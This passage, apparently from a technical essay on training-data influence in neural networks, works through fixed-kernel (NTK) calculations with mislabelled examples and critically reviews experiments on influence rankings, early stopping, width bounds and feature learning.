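The vector $y-\tilde y$ is zero except at the mislabelled examples, where it is $+2$ or $-2$. A vector with isolated spikes among similar inputs lies mostly in slow modes. Li and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks and data in tight clusters, where each cluster has one correct label and a limited fraction of wrong ones. The network learns to predict the correct label even for mislabelled training examples after a number of steps that depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of examples. It needs many more steps to fit the wrong labels.

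Slow modes can also delay the fitting of correctly labelled examples. The dusk photograph had a correct label but kept its residual because it had no near-copies. An example that becomes influential late in training may therefore be mislabelled or just unusual.

### Three examples, one of them mislabelled

A small constructed case shows how far the ranking can change. The test input and all three training examples truly belong to class $+1$, but the third training example has the wrong label, $-1$. The kernel values are

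$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.8\\0.8&1&0.8\\0.8&0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad k(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0.85\\0.85\\0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The test input is therefore slightly more similar to the correct examples than to the mislabelled one. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In the fast mode all three examples move together, and the slow modes contain the differences between them. Correct labels would lie entirely in the fast mode. With the wrong label, the residuals are

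$$r_{\text{correct}}(t)=\tfrac13e^{-2.6t}+\tfrac23e^{-0.2t},\qquad r_{\text{mislabelled}}(t)=\tfrac13e^{-2.6t}-\tfrac43e^{-0.2t}.$$

Once the fast term has decayed, the mislabelled example's residual is twice as large as a correctly labelled example's. The mislabelled example's residual grows at first, from 1 to 1.12 at about $t=0.5$, because the two correctly labelled examples together push its output towards $+1$ harder than its own label pushes it towards $-1$. Until about $t=1.4$, the model assigns the mislabelled example to its true class, as in the theorem by Li and colleagues.

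The prediction for the test input is

$$f_t(x)=0.314\,\bigl(1-e^{-2.6t}\bigr)+0.667\,\bigl(1-e^{-0.2t}\bigr).$$

Without the mislabelled example, the remaining labels agree and the prediction is $0.944\,(1-e^{-1.8t})$. Without one of the correct examples, the remaining labels disagree and the prediction is $0.5\,(1-e^{-0.2t})$. The table gives the change that leaving out each kind of example would cause, which is the removal effect with its sign reversed.

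| | $t=0.1$ | $t=1$ | $t=10$ | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from all three examples | 0.085 | 0.412 | 0.891 | 0.981 |
| Change without the mislabelled example | +0.070 | +0.377 | +0.054 | −0.036 |
| Change without one correct example | −0.075 | −0.321 | −0.458 | −0.481 |

A correct example is the most influential, measured by the size of the removal effect, until about $t=0.23$. During this period, removing an example mainly removes its own push, and the correct examples push slightly harder because they are more similar to the test input.

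The mislabelled example is then the most influential until about $t=2.25$. Because its label is wrong, the model has to learn most of the prediction through the slow modes. Without this example, the model would learn quickly and output 0.79 by $t=1$ instead of 0.41.

After that, a correct example is again the most influential. The prediction of the model trained on all three examples gradually approaches that of the model trained without the mislabelled one, so the mislabelled example matters less and less. If a correct example is removed, the two that remain have opposite labels and the prediction never gets above 0.5, so the effect of removing it keeps growing.

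Leaving out the mislabelled example raises the prediction until about $t=14.5$ and lowers it afterwards. At the end of training, the model has to output $-1$ for the mislabelled example and $+1$ for the other two, so its output rises in the direction away from the mislabelled example. The test input lies slightly on that side, so the wrong label ends up helping the prediction a little.

This sign change depends on the exact numbers. If the kernel value between the test input and the mislabelled example were 0.76 instead of 0.75, leaving that example out would still raise the prediction by 0.029 at the end of training, though the same examples would become most influential in the same order. This calculation shows that rank and sign can change with a constant kernel, but not how often they do.

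### Do wrong labels do harm once the model has fitted them?

In the three-example case, the prediction gets closer to the correct value of 1 throughout training, so stopping early would make it less accurate. The usual reason for stopping early is that fitting wrong labels late in training makes predictions worse, which doesn't happen here.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, analysed this question for fixed kernels and large random datasets. In their model, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random and the rest follow a simple linear rule. The kernel has two parts that matter. A linear part, of strength $p$, lets the model learn the shared rule. The remaining part, of strength $q$, adds to each example's kernel value with itself but hardly at all to the values between different examples, so the model can use it to fit a random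 label without much effect elsewhere. Without a regulariser, early stopping lowers the test error exactly when

$$\frac pq>\frac{1}{\dfrac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1}.$$

With 10% random labels, the threshold is about 1.06. Below it, the test error falls until the model has fitted every label, including the random ones. The amount of training data doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how much stopping early can help.

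The result concerns average test error, not the influence of individual examples, but it gives a reason to think that a large push late in training need not be harmful. A mislabelled example can keep a large residual for a long time while doing little damage to predictions for other inputs, if the kernel keeps the effect of fitting it local. The same paper reports that larger, deeper networks trained on noisy photographs also showed little deterioration, but leaves open whether they learn a similar kernel.

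### Change without a changing kernel

Influence can also change for other reasons. Lee and colleagues attribute the reversals they predict, and sharp peaks in influence, to distinct stages in what a network learns. The three-example case has no such stages, and the model's features are fixed.

*Dynamic Influence Tracker* (Xu and Wu, 2025) provides some evidence that the influence of training examples can change even when a model's features are fixed. Xu and Wu picked 256 training examples at random, left each one out of one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a time, and recorded how the loss changed. They then standardised the scores within each epoch and grouped the examples by how their scores developed. One of their models was logistic regression, a classifier that is linear in its parameters and so has a fixed kernel. On four datasets, between 65% and 86% of the examples had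 stable influence in this model. The influence of the others rose, fell, or fluctuated.

The kernel of a logistic regression model can't change, so a changing kernel can't explain these results. But they aren't a clean test of the mechanism described here. Logistic regression uses cross-entropy loss, so its residuals don't follow the linear equation, and training on random batches probably causes some of the fluctuation.

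### Different measures, different answers

In the three-example case, the answer to "which example matters most at time $t$?" depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Most influential example |
|---|---|
| Instantaneous influence | Correct until $t=0.09$, then mislabelled |
| Accumulated share | Correct until $t=0.18$, then mislabelled |
| Reweighting effect on the prediction | Correct until $t=0.22$, mislabelled until 2.0, correct until 10.4, then mislabelled |
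| Removal effect on the prediction | Correct until $t=0.23$, mislabelled until 2.25, then correct |
| Removal effect on the test loss | Correct throughout |

At the end of training, the mislabelled example has an accumulated share of −4.90 and each correct example has one of 2.94. The shares add up to a prediction of 0.98. The mislabelled example is the most influential by this measure, yet leaving it out would change the prediction by just 0.036. The shares are large because the examples push the prediction in opposite directions for a long time. Without the mislabelled example, each correct one would have a share of only 0.47.

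At $t=10$, giving the mislabelled example slightly more weight raises the prediction at a rate of 0.058 per unit of weight, but removing the example also raises it, by 0.054. Extra weight speeds up the slow modes, so the model resolves the conflict between the labels sooner, while removal eliminates the conflict. Using the reweighting effect to estimate the effect of removal would therefore give the wrong sign.

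Measuring influence on the test loss instead of the prediction changes the ranking again. If $u$ is the test residual and $d$ the change in the prediction when an example is left out, the test loss changes by

$$-u\,d+\tfrac12d^2 .$$

At $t=1$, $u$ is 0.588. Leaving out the mislabelled example moves the prediction 0.377 towards the correct value, and the loss falls by 0.151. Leaving out a correctly labelled example moves the prediction only 0.321, but away from the correct value, and the loss rises by 0.240. Squared error increases more when the prediction moves away from the label than it decreases when the prediction moves the same distance towards it. Here, the difference is large enough that a correctly labelled example remains the most influential throughout training.

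Methods that keep only the first-order term, $-u\,d$, miss this difference. In Xu and Wu's method, for example, the user can choose a query, a direction in parameter space that represents the behaviour of interest, such as the prediction or the test loss. For a single test input and a period that begins at the start of training, switching from the prediction query to the test-loss query multiplies every example's score by the same number, so both queries rank the examples identically. In the three-example case at $t=1$, even exact values of $d$ would give first-order loss changes of 0.222 for the mislabelled example and 0.189 for a correct one, which is the wrong order.

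A score computed only at the end of training doesn't show how the ranking changed along the way. Measured by removal effect, the final scores are 0.481 for a correct example and 0.036 for the mislabelled one, even though the mislabelled example mattered more earlier in training. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues note, Hessian-based influence functions can't separate an example's effect during pretraining from its effect during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task).

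Sindlinger and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question even the exact removal effect as a target for influence estimates, partly because it can miss the effects of groups of examples. At the end of training in the three-example case, leaving out either correct example lowers the prediction by 0.481, which suggests that leaving out both would lower it by about 0.96. Leaving out both actually lowers it by 1.73, from 0.98 to −0.75, because only the mislabelled example is left.

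## What did the experiments on image data show?

The calculations so far used invented kernel values and at most 51 examples. Zhang and Zhang applied the theory to thousands of real images in four experiments. The first was the only one in which they compared the predicted effects of removing images with the effects measured by retraining networks without them. In the other three, they followed the top-ranked images during training, repeated this with many wrong labels, and measured how much influential images add to the model's complexity.

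### The networks and the two tasks

The experiments used two tasks, telling handwritten sevens from nines (MNIST) and telling cars from planes (CIFAR-10). Each task had 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, labeled $+1$ or $-1$. The networks were the two-layer ReLU networks described earlier, with 10,000 to 80,000 hidden neurons and fixed output weights. The widest had about 63 million trainable weights for the digits and 246 million for the photographs, far more than the number of labels. Training lasted 5,000 epochs, each a single step on the full training set.

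### Do the predictions match retraining?

In the first experiment, Zhang and Zhang took the 40 most influential training images, retrained the network without each one in turn, and recorded the change in test loss. They compared these changes with what the end-of-training formula gives for an infinitely wide network. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of values lie to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only how the two sets of values are ranked.

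| Hidden neurons | Digits, Pearson | Digits, Spearman | Cars and planes, Pearson | Cars and planes, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

(The conference version of Zhang and Zhang's paper has 0.9925 instead of 0.9955 for the widest digit network, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

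The agreement is good and improves as the networks get wider, as the theory predicts. The ranking of the images is less reliable than the sizes of the effects, especially for cars and planes in the narrower networks.

The test is easier than the correlations suggest. If the 40 images included 20 helpful and 20 harmful ones, a method that got every sign right but ordered the images at random within each group would still reach a Spearman correlation of about 0.75. The 40 images are also less than 1% of the training set. The researchers presumably used the formula to select them, since finding the most influential images by retraining would take 5,000 runs. If so, the comparison can't show whether the formula missed other influential images.

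Zhang and Zhang also report close agreement when they repeated the comparison with images from all ten classes of each dataset, using a regularisation strength of $\lambda=4$ for the digits and $\lambda=10$ for the photographs. They don't give the value for the two-class comparison, although it can affect the accuracy a great deal. Sun and Valaee later trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons to tell threes from eights, and used influence estimates to remove the effect of training images from it. The resulting models matched retrained ones more closely when $\lambda$ was larger, but a larger $\lambda$ also made the network less accurate on test images.

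### Which images rank highest as training proceeds?

In the second experiment, Zhang and Zhang used the closed form to show the most influential training images for a selection of test images at times 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and infinity. They did not compare these results with retraining. Their formula has $2t/n$ in the exponent, so the finite times are 0.0004, 0.004, 0.04, 0.4 and 4 in the notation used here. The most influential images generally changed from one time to another on both tasks.

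These times cover most of the learning process. An eigenmode needs an eigenvalue above 1,700 to be half learned by the first time, and the eigenvalues of this kernel matrix sum to only 2,500, so the first ranking is probably close to a ranking by similarity alone. By the last finite time, every eigenmode with an eigenvalue above 0.17 is at least half learned, and later changes come mostly from slower eigenmodes.

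The results show that the top image can change with real data and a fixed kernel, but not how often. Zhang and Zhang present individual cases and don't report how many test images had a new top image or how far the old one fell.

They also didn't check the intermediate rankings against retraining. The networks they retrained for the first experiment passed through every earlier step before reaching step 5,000, so they could have checked the rankings for 40 images by recording the networks' test outputs at a few of those steps, with almost no extra computation. They would also have had to define what influence means at a step before the end of training, which they didn't do.

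The intermediate rankings have some theoretical support. The proof behind the first experiment limits the gap between a sufficiently wide network and its linear approximation throughout training. But the proof requires a regulariser, which the tracking formula lacks. Xu and Wu's single-epoch deletions don't provide the missing check, because they differ from leaving an example out from the start.

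### What happened when 40% of the labels were wrong?

In the third experiment, Zhang and Zhang flipped the labels of 2,000 of the 5,000 training images (40%). At successive times, they found the most influential training images for each of the 1,000 test images and recorded what proportion were mislabelled. At first, most of these images were correctly labelled. Mislabelled images then became the majority, and later their proportion gradually declined.

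The correctly labelled majority at the start probably has little to do with learning. At that point, the training image most similar to the test image has the most influence. If the flips are random, that image has a correct label about 60% of the time, even before the network has learned anything.

The rise of the mislabelled images requires learning, and a tight cluster of similar images shows roughly how it happens. Suppose the cluster contains only planes, and 40% of their labels are flipped from $+1$ to $-1$. The fast eigenmode first fits the cluster's average label, $0.6-0.4=0.2$. This leaves each correctly labelled plane with a residual of 0.8 and each mislabelled one with a residual of $-1.2$. A mislabelled plane now has 1.5 times the instantaneous influence of a correctly labelled one that is equally similar to the test image. It ranks higher unless the correctly labelled plane is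 at least 50% more similar, which is unlikely in a tight cluster.

The difference is larger when fewer labels are wrong. If a fraction $\rho$ of the labels in the cluster is flipped, the ratio of the residuals is $(1-\rho)/\rho$, which is 9 when 10% of the labels are wrong. Each mislabelled image then has much more influence relative to its neighbours.

The final decline is harder to explain. Zhang and Zhang attribute it to the model having learned the wrong labels by then. That explains why the mislabelled images influence the model less, but so do the correctly labelled ones. If both kinds of residual shrink at the same rate, as they do in the simple cluster, the ratio stays at 1.5 and the ranking by instantaneous influence doesn't change.

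Removal effects are a possible explanation. At the end of training, they combine the leave-one-out residuals with the label coefficients $c_i(x)$, which can differ far more between examples than the kernel values do. In the earlier three-example calculation, the kernel values with the test input were 0.85 and 0.75, but the coefficients were 0.481 and $-0.019$. When the coefficients vary this much, a factor of 1.5 in the residuals seldom determines which image ranks higher, and the proportion of mislabelled images at the top may fall back towards 40%. Whether this happened depends on which measure of influence the experiment used.

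### Does this explain why early stopping works?

Zhang and Zhang suggest that the experiment helps explain why early stopping prevents overfitting. In their interpretation, the model begins to learn the wrong labels when mislabelled images start to dominate the ranking, so a model stopped before then depends mostly on correct labels.

The order of learning agrees with the theorem by Li and colleagues on clustered data with wrong labels, but the theorem doesn't cover this experiment. It requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and it limits the proportion of wrong labels in each cluster. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the limit is 25%, well below the 40% that Zhang and Zhang used.

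The experiments by Li and colleagues go beyond their theorem. They trained a four-layer network on 50,000 handwritten digits after replacing half the labels with random ones. With early stopping, the network still assigned nearly all the training images to their true classes. This ten-class task is easier than their two-class experiment because about 55% of the labels are still correct and each wrong class gets only about 5%. In the two-class experiment, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only three to two.

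Li and colleagues also provide evidence about the residuals. They trained a 1,000-neuron network on 400 artificial inputs in two clusters, with about 15% of the labels wrong. After 80 steps, the losses on mislabelled inputs were clearly separate from those on the others. After 4,500 steps, the two distributions overlapped because the network had fitted the wrong labels too. They found a similar early separation in an ordinary deep network with 20 layers, trained on photographs with 30% of the labels randomised. A large loss means a large residual, so these measurements support the explanation for why mislabelled images gain influence.

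An image can have more influence than any other without making the prediction worse. In the cluster with 40% wrong labels, each mislabelled plane affects the output more than each correctly labelled one, but there are fewer of them. Averaged over the cluster, the mislabelled planes contribute $0.4\times(-1.2)=-0.48$ and the correctly labelled planes contribute $0.6\times0.8=0.48$. These cancel, so the output stays at 0.2, on the correct side of zero. At this stage, a mislabelled image would rank first for nearly every test image near the cluster, although the model classifies those test images correctly.

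Training should therefore not necessarily stop when mislabelled images begin to dominate the ranking. Zhang and Zhang plot only the ranking, and they would also need to plot test accuracy to connect the two.

A formula from Boncoraglio and Zdeborová gives a rough idea of how much label noise it takes before early stopping helps. The kernel in these experiments has a linear part of strength $p=1/4$ and a remaining part of strength $q=1/4$, so $p/q=1$ and the formula gives a threshold of about 11% random labels. Half of random labels are correct by chance in a two-class task, so this corresponds to flipping nearly 6% of the labels. Flipping 40% is equivalent to randomising 80%, far above the threshold.

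For their type of data, early stopping would help at the noise level in the experiment. With only 5% of the labels flipped, it would not help, but mislabelled examples would still tend to have larger residuals than correctly labelled ones. Mislabelled images could therefore rise in the ranking in the same way even in a model that improves until the end of training. Their inputs are random points without clusters, so the exact threshold may not apply to photographs.

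Even where early stopping helps, the gain may be small. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová map the difference in test error between the best stopping time and the end of training for a kernel with $p/q$ of about 0.53. The highest contour on their map is 0.4 percentage points.

They also tested real networks on 5,600 photographs of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. Models with fixed features and small or shallow networks became less accurate on cats and dogs late in training, while larger and deeper networks were most accurate after they fitted all the random labels. Zhang and Zhang's interpretation is therefore more plausible for shallow networks like theirs than for deep ones.

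### Why do influential images add complexity?

In the fourth experiment, Zhang and Zhang examined how influential training images differ from the rest. The least influential photographs of planes were mostly taken in daylight or at airports, while the most influential had more varied backgrounds, such as grassland, dusk or midnight.

To put a number on this difference, they measured the model's complexity by $\sqrt{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}$, the total distance that the parameters move in the fixed-kernel regime. The contribution of a group $G$ of training images is the amount by which the complexity falls when the group is left out:

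$$C(G)=\sqrt{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}-\sqrt{y_{\setminus G}^{\top}\,K_{\setminus G}^{-1}\,y_{\setminus G}},$$

where $y_{\setminus G}$ and $K_{\setminus G}$ are the labels and kernel matrix of the remaining images. They sorted the training images by influence and divided them into ten groups, from most harmful to most helpful. The two groups at the ends contributed the most complexity on both tasks. According to their interpretation, the most helpful images make the model more complex and more accurate, while the most harmful ones make it more complex and less accurate.

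Much of this pattern follows from algebra. Leaving out a single example $i$ lowers the square of the complexity by exactly

$$\tilde r_i^{\,2}\,\bigl[K^{-1}\bigr]_{ii},$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is the leave-one-out residual at the end of training. The same residual is a factor in the example's removal effect on every prediction. If the other examples already predict an image's label well, $\tilde r_i$ is small, so the image has little influence and adds little complexity. And because the residual appears as a square, a large one adds complexity whether the image helps or harms predictions.

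The factor $[K^{-1}]_{ii}$ is larger for an image that closely resembles others in the training set. Such an image with a wrong label can therefore add much more complexity than an unusual image with a correct label. In the earlier invented example, the dusk photograph raises the complexity from 1 to 1.24, while the mislabelled input in the three-example case raises it from 1.05 to 3.67.

Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, found the same pattern in a similar two-layer network after replacing each image with a sum of all the training images, weighted by their similarity to it. This is a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images called Fashion-MNIST, the most harmful and most helpful groups again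 added the most complexity. The algebra holds for any kernel matrix that has an inverse, so many other models should probably show a similar result.

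## How well does the fixed-kernel picture describe real networks?

A network of finite width can depart from the closed form in two ways. Its initial kernel differs somewhat from the infinite-width kernel because it is an average over a limited number of random neurons, and the kernel also changes during training. The initial difference has little effect on attribution, because a researcher can compute the network's actual initial kernel and use it in the same formulas. The change during training is more serious because the closed form assumes a constant $K$.

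### How wide is wide enough?

Zhang and Zhang's theorem on regularised two-layer ReLU networks gives a width that is enough for a network to end training close to the infinite-width prediction. Let $m$ be the number of hidden neurons, $\epsilon$ the tolerated error in a prediction, $\delta$ the probability of an unlucky initialisation, and $\kappa$ the standard deviation of the initial input weights. For $0<\lambda<\sqrt n$, the theorem requires

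$$\kappa\lesssim\frac{\sqrt{\delta}\,\lambda\,\epsilon}{n},\qquad m\gtrsim\frac{n^8}{\kappa^2\,\epsilon^2\,\delta^4\,\lambda^6},$$

where the curved signs hide constants that the theorem leaves unspecified.

The required width grows faster than $n^8$ because $\kappa$ has to shrink as the training set grows. With the largest $\kappa$ allowed, the second condition becomes $m\gtrsim n^{10}/(\epsilon^4\delta^5\lambda^8)$. Doubling the training set multiplies the required width by about a thousand, and halving $\lambda$ multiplies it by 256. For 5,000 images, $\lambda=4$, an error of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives about $10^{41}$ neurons if the hidden constants are 1, compared with 80,000 in the widest network in the experiments.

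These powers come from a chain of worst-case estimates. Each neuron's gradient carries a factor $1/\sqrt m$, so the training examples together pull on one neuron with a strength of at most $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the length of the residual vector. That length starts at about $\sqrt n$. The proof uses only the fact that the total loss never rises, so it allows the residuals to stay that large throughout training. The regulariser pulls the neuron back at rate $\lambda$, which limits its movement to about $n/(\lambda\sqrt m)$. Dividing this distance by $\kappa$ limits the share of neurons that can switch on or off for a given input, and therefore the change in the kernel. Carried through to a test prediction, and leaving out $\delta$, the gap between the network and its linear approximation is at most about

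$$\frac{n^4}{\lambda^3\,\kappa\,\sqrt m}.$$

Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $m$ gives the $n^8$. In actual training, the residuals shrink and many of the pushes cancel, so the formula can hold for a much narrower network.

A second theorem extends the same error bound to the effect of removing a training image on the test loss. But to rank the images correctly, the error has to be smaller than the gaps between their effects, and removing one image out of 5,000 usually has a very small effect. Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the required width by 10,000. The theorem bounds the errors separately for the full network and the network trained without the image. If both networks start from the same random weights, their errors are probably similar and largely cancel when subtracted, which may be another reason why the experiments worked at far smaller widths.

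### Small initial weights make the kernel easier to change

Training can switch neurons on and off more easily when the initial input weights are small, as they were in Zhang and Zhang's experiments ($\kappa=0.01$). About half the neurons are active on a given input, and each contributes to the output with a factor $1/\sqrt m$. To move the output by 1, training therefore has to shift the active neurons' values of $w_h\cdot x$ by about $2/\sqrt m$ on average. This shift is 0.02 with 10,000 neurons and 0.007 with 80,000, while the initial values of $w_h\cdot x$ have a standard deviation of only 0.01.

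By this rough count, many neurons probably switched on or off during training, so the kernel probably changed, especially in the narrower networks. Zhu's paired neurons would have avoided this problem because they cancel the initial output without small input weights. The experiments compared influence scores rather than kernels, and two sets of scores can correlate highly even if the kernel changes, for instance if the change rescales all the scores by a similar factor.

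### The regulariser missing from the tracking formula

Zhang and Zhang's proof covers all of training, but its bounds all have $\lambda$ in the denominator, so they don't apply to their tracking formula, which has no regulariser. Without the regulariser, the first step of the proof bounds a neuron's movement by about $nt/\sqrt m$ instead of $n/(\lambda\sqrt m)$. This bound is useful early in training but grows indefinitely with training time $t$.

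The simplest fix would be to track influence with the regularised closed form, which is no harder to compute. The rankings would then apply to the regularised networks that the theorem covers.

Plenk and colleagues provide a guarantee for the case without a regulariser, though for different networks. They consider fully connected networks with any fixed number of layers and a linear last layer, trained by gradient flow. The activation must be smooth enough to have two continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Let $f_t^{\text{lin}}$ be the prediction of the network's linear approximation, trained from the same initial weights. Their theorem gives constants $C$ and $c$ such that, with high probability and for large enough $m$,

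$$\bigl|f_t(x)-f_t^{\text{lin}}(x)\bigr|\le C\,\frac{(\log m)^c}{\sqrt m}$$

for every time $t\ge0$ and every input in a bounded region. Apart from the logarithm, quadrupling the width halves the limit.

The proof relies on the network's second derivatives, which also shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, so the gradient of a wide network's output changes little over any fixed distance in parameter space. The proof must then show that training moves the parameters only a limited distance. With a regulariser, this requires a convex loss whose gradient stays bounded. Without one, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the outputs must stay between two fixed multiples of the remaining loss, so that training slows down only as it approaches the minimum. Half the sum of squared errors meets this condition because the squared length of its gradient is always twice the loss.

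The theorem therefore covers squared error without a regulariser ($\lambda=0$) at all times, as the tracking formula requires. This case needs an invertible kernel matrix, which excludes duplicate training examples. The theorem also doesn't give the values of $C$ or the minimum width, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular network is wide enough.

Plenk and colleagues also measured the kernel in a four-layer network trained with cross-entropy to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They tracked the kernel value of each of three inputs with itself. With ordinary labels and no regulariser, these values kept growing. With labels that gave both classes some probability, they stabilised at levels clearly different from their starting values. With a regularisation strength of 0.01, they stayed almost constant even at fairly low width. This is encouraging for regularised networks,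 but influence depends on the kernel values between a test input and the training examples, and the three self-values don't show how those behaved.

### Does attention rule out a fixed kernel?

Minoza and colleagues argue that their two-layer network with simplified attention can't have a fixed kernel at any practical width. Attention replaces each image with a weighted sum of all the images, which changes the matrix of inner products between images from $G$ to $G^3$.

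Cubing a matrix cubes its eigenvalues and therefore its condition number, which here is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one. If the condition number of $G$ is $q$, the paper's width requirement is of order $q^6\,n\log n$. The measured $q$ is about 1,200 for MNIST and 8,700 for CIFAR-10, so the requirement is more than $10^{24}$ neurons for MNIST and $10^{29}$ for CIFAR-10.

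However, the proof derives this width from an upper bound on the difference between the finite and infinite kernels, so it shows that a width above the threshold is sufficient but not that a smaller width fails. If a smaller width did imply failure, Zhang and Zhang's theorem would rule out their own networks. The same inference would exclude the ordinary ReLU network that Minoza and colleagues use as their example of convergence, since they give its required width as order $q^2\,n\log n$, which is about $10^{12}$ neurons for MNIST.

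Their measurements don't settle the question either. They trained networks of up to 4,096 neurons on all ten classes and measured the distance between each network's predictions and those of its infinite-width limit:

| Distance from the infinite-width predictions | 16 neurons | 1,024 neurons | 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary ReLU network | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, with attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
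| CIFAR-10, ordinary ReLU network | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The distance grows with width for the attention network, whereas the theory of wide networks predicts that it should shrink. But on CIFAR-10 the attention network is much closer to its limit than the ordinary network at every width in the table. Part of the distance may come from differences in training, since the networks were trained with Adam and cross-entropy, while the infinite-width predictions apparently come from kernel ridge regression, which corresponds to squared error. That part needn't shrink to zero at any width. When Minoza and colleagues compared the kernels directly, using a measure that ignores their overall scale, the attention network's kernel did approach its limit as the network got wider.

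They measured how often influence scores change sign when an attacker alters the training images by at most 0.03 per pixel value. They counted how many of the 10% of training images with the most helpful scores became harmful. With their standard attack on ten classes, 28.9% changed sign in the attention network on MNIST and 3.3% in the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 19.1% and 3.1%. With only cars and planes, the two networks had similar rates, at 14.0% and 15.5%.

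These results show that influence scores can be fragile. They don't show that the fixed-kernel formula is inaccurate, because Minoza and colleagues computed all the scores from kernels measured on the networks and didn't compare them with retraining. Their leave-one-out formula also removes an image only from the kernel matrix, although every other image's features in this network depend on it. This dependence makes the results hard to transfer to language models, where attention combines the words of one text rather than different training examples.

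### When training changes the kernel

The main objection to the fixed-kernel picture is that the kernels of many useful networks change a great deal during training. In feature learning, the network's internal representation of an input changes as it trains, usually in ways that suit the task. Two photographs with similar representations at initialization may have different ones after training. An example's instantaneous influence is then $k_t(x,x_i)\,r_i(t)$, and both factors change over time.

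A network with one hidden neuron and no activation function is enough to show the effect. Describe each photograph by two numbers: $+1$ for a plane or $-1$ for a car, and $+1.2$ for a blue sky or $-1.2$ for a grey one. The training set has one photograph of each of the four combinations, with planes labelled $+1$ and cars $-1$. The network is $f(x)=u\,(w\cdot x)$, where $u$ starts at 0.5 and $w$ at zero. Its kernel is

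$$k_t(x,x')=u^2\;x\cdot x'+(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x').$$

At the start, the second term is zero and the sky affects the kernel more than the object does. Suppose the test photograph shows a plane under a blue sky. Its kernel value with the training plane under a grey sky is $0.25\times(1-1.44)=-0.11$, so the training plane pushes the test output in the wrong direction even though it is correctly labelled. The training car under a blue sky also pushes the output in the wrong direction.

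During training, $w$ grows only in the direction that separates planes from cars, because the pushes along the sky direction cancel. The kernel's second term then makes all planes more similar to one another. The kernel value between the test photograph and the grey-sky plane rises to zero when the output for planes is about 0.30, and ends at $+0.38$. Both photographs therefore push the test output in the right direction for most of the learning.

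If the kernel stayed at its initial value, they would push it in the wrong direction throughout. Because the residuals of the four photographs always have the same size in this example, a fixed-kernel calculation would show no change in the ranking or in any sign. The kernel causes the entire change here, whereas the residuals caused it in the earlier example with the mislabelled photograph.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) credit linearised networks with explaining how a network's architecture affects what it learns easily, and with accurately predicting average test error for networks in the linearised regime. But linearised networks don't learn features, so predictions based on them often overestimate how much data an ordinary network needs. If the correct answer depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, a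 nonlinear network can find those directions, and researchers have proved that it can then learn from fewer examples than a kernel method needs.

This matters for attribution because a training example can help a network build a feature that it later uses on very different inputs. Removing the example would change the kernel, and the fixed-kernel formula for the removal effect has no term for that change.

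### Width doesn't settle the matter

This objection can apply even to infinitely wide networks, because they can still learn features. The fixed-kernel limit depends on dividing the sum over neurons by $\sqrt m$. If the network divides by $m$ instead, each neuron contributes less to the output, and the weights have to move further to produce the same change in the output. Simon and colleagues say it is widely accepted that infinitely wide networks with this scaling learn features.

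The scale of the output has the same effect at a fixed width. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three neurons. When they multiplied the average of the neurons' contributions by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used, which researchers call rich training. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell, which researchers call lazy training. Whether the closed form applies to a network therefore depends on how its output and initial weights scale, as well as on its width.

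### Can a regulariser keep a network close to its linear approximation?

A penalty on the distance from the initial weights also makes training lazier. Sun and Valaee tested this on their network for telling threes from eights. They trained the network and its linear approximation side by side on 10,000 images for 4,000 full-batch steps with squared error, and repeated this for several values of $\lambda$. At each stage they compared the parameters of the two models and their predictions on test images.

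With a stronger regulariser, the network followed its linear approximation more closely throughout training, and both converged faster. The network had 2,048 neurons per layer, which is much closer to ordinary practice than the widths in the theorems. The comparison is also a direct check on predictions during training.

The lower test accuracy at larger $\lambda$ may mean that the regulariser prevented useful feature learning. But a strong regulariser would also reduce the accuracy of a fixed-kernel model, because it stops the slow eigenmodes from reaching their full level. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much feature learning improves accuracy.

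Retraining a lightly regularised network with strong regularisation (a large $\lambda$) gives more reliable influence scores, but they describe a different and less accurate model. This is reasonable when someone needs predictable data removal and can accept lower accuracy. It is less useful for explaining why the original network made a particular prediction.

### Kernels measured on trained networks

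A common reply to the objection about feature learning is that the kernel needn't be the initial one. The equation for the prediction's rate of change is exact at any width if it uses the current kernel. A researcher can therefore save the network at time $t_0$, measure its kernel, and restart the closed form from there. If the kernel stays nearly constant between $t_0$ and $t$, then without a regulariser

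$$f_t(x)\approx f_{t_0}(x)+k_{t_0}(x)^{\top}K_{t_0}^{-1}\Bigl(I-\exp\bigl(-K_{t_0}(t-t_0)\bigr)\Bigr)\bigl(y-f_{t_0}(X)\bigr).$$

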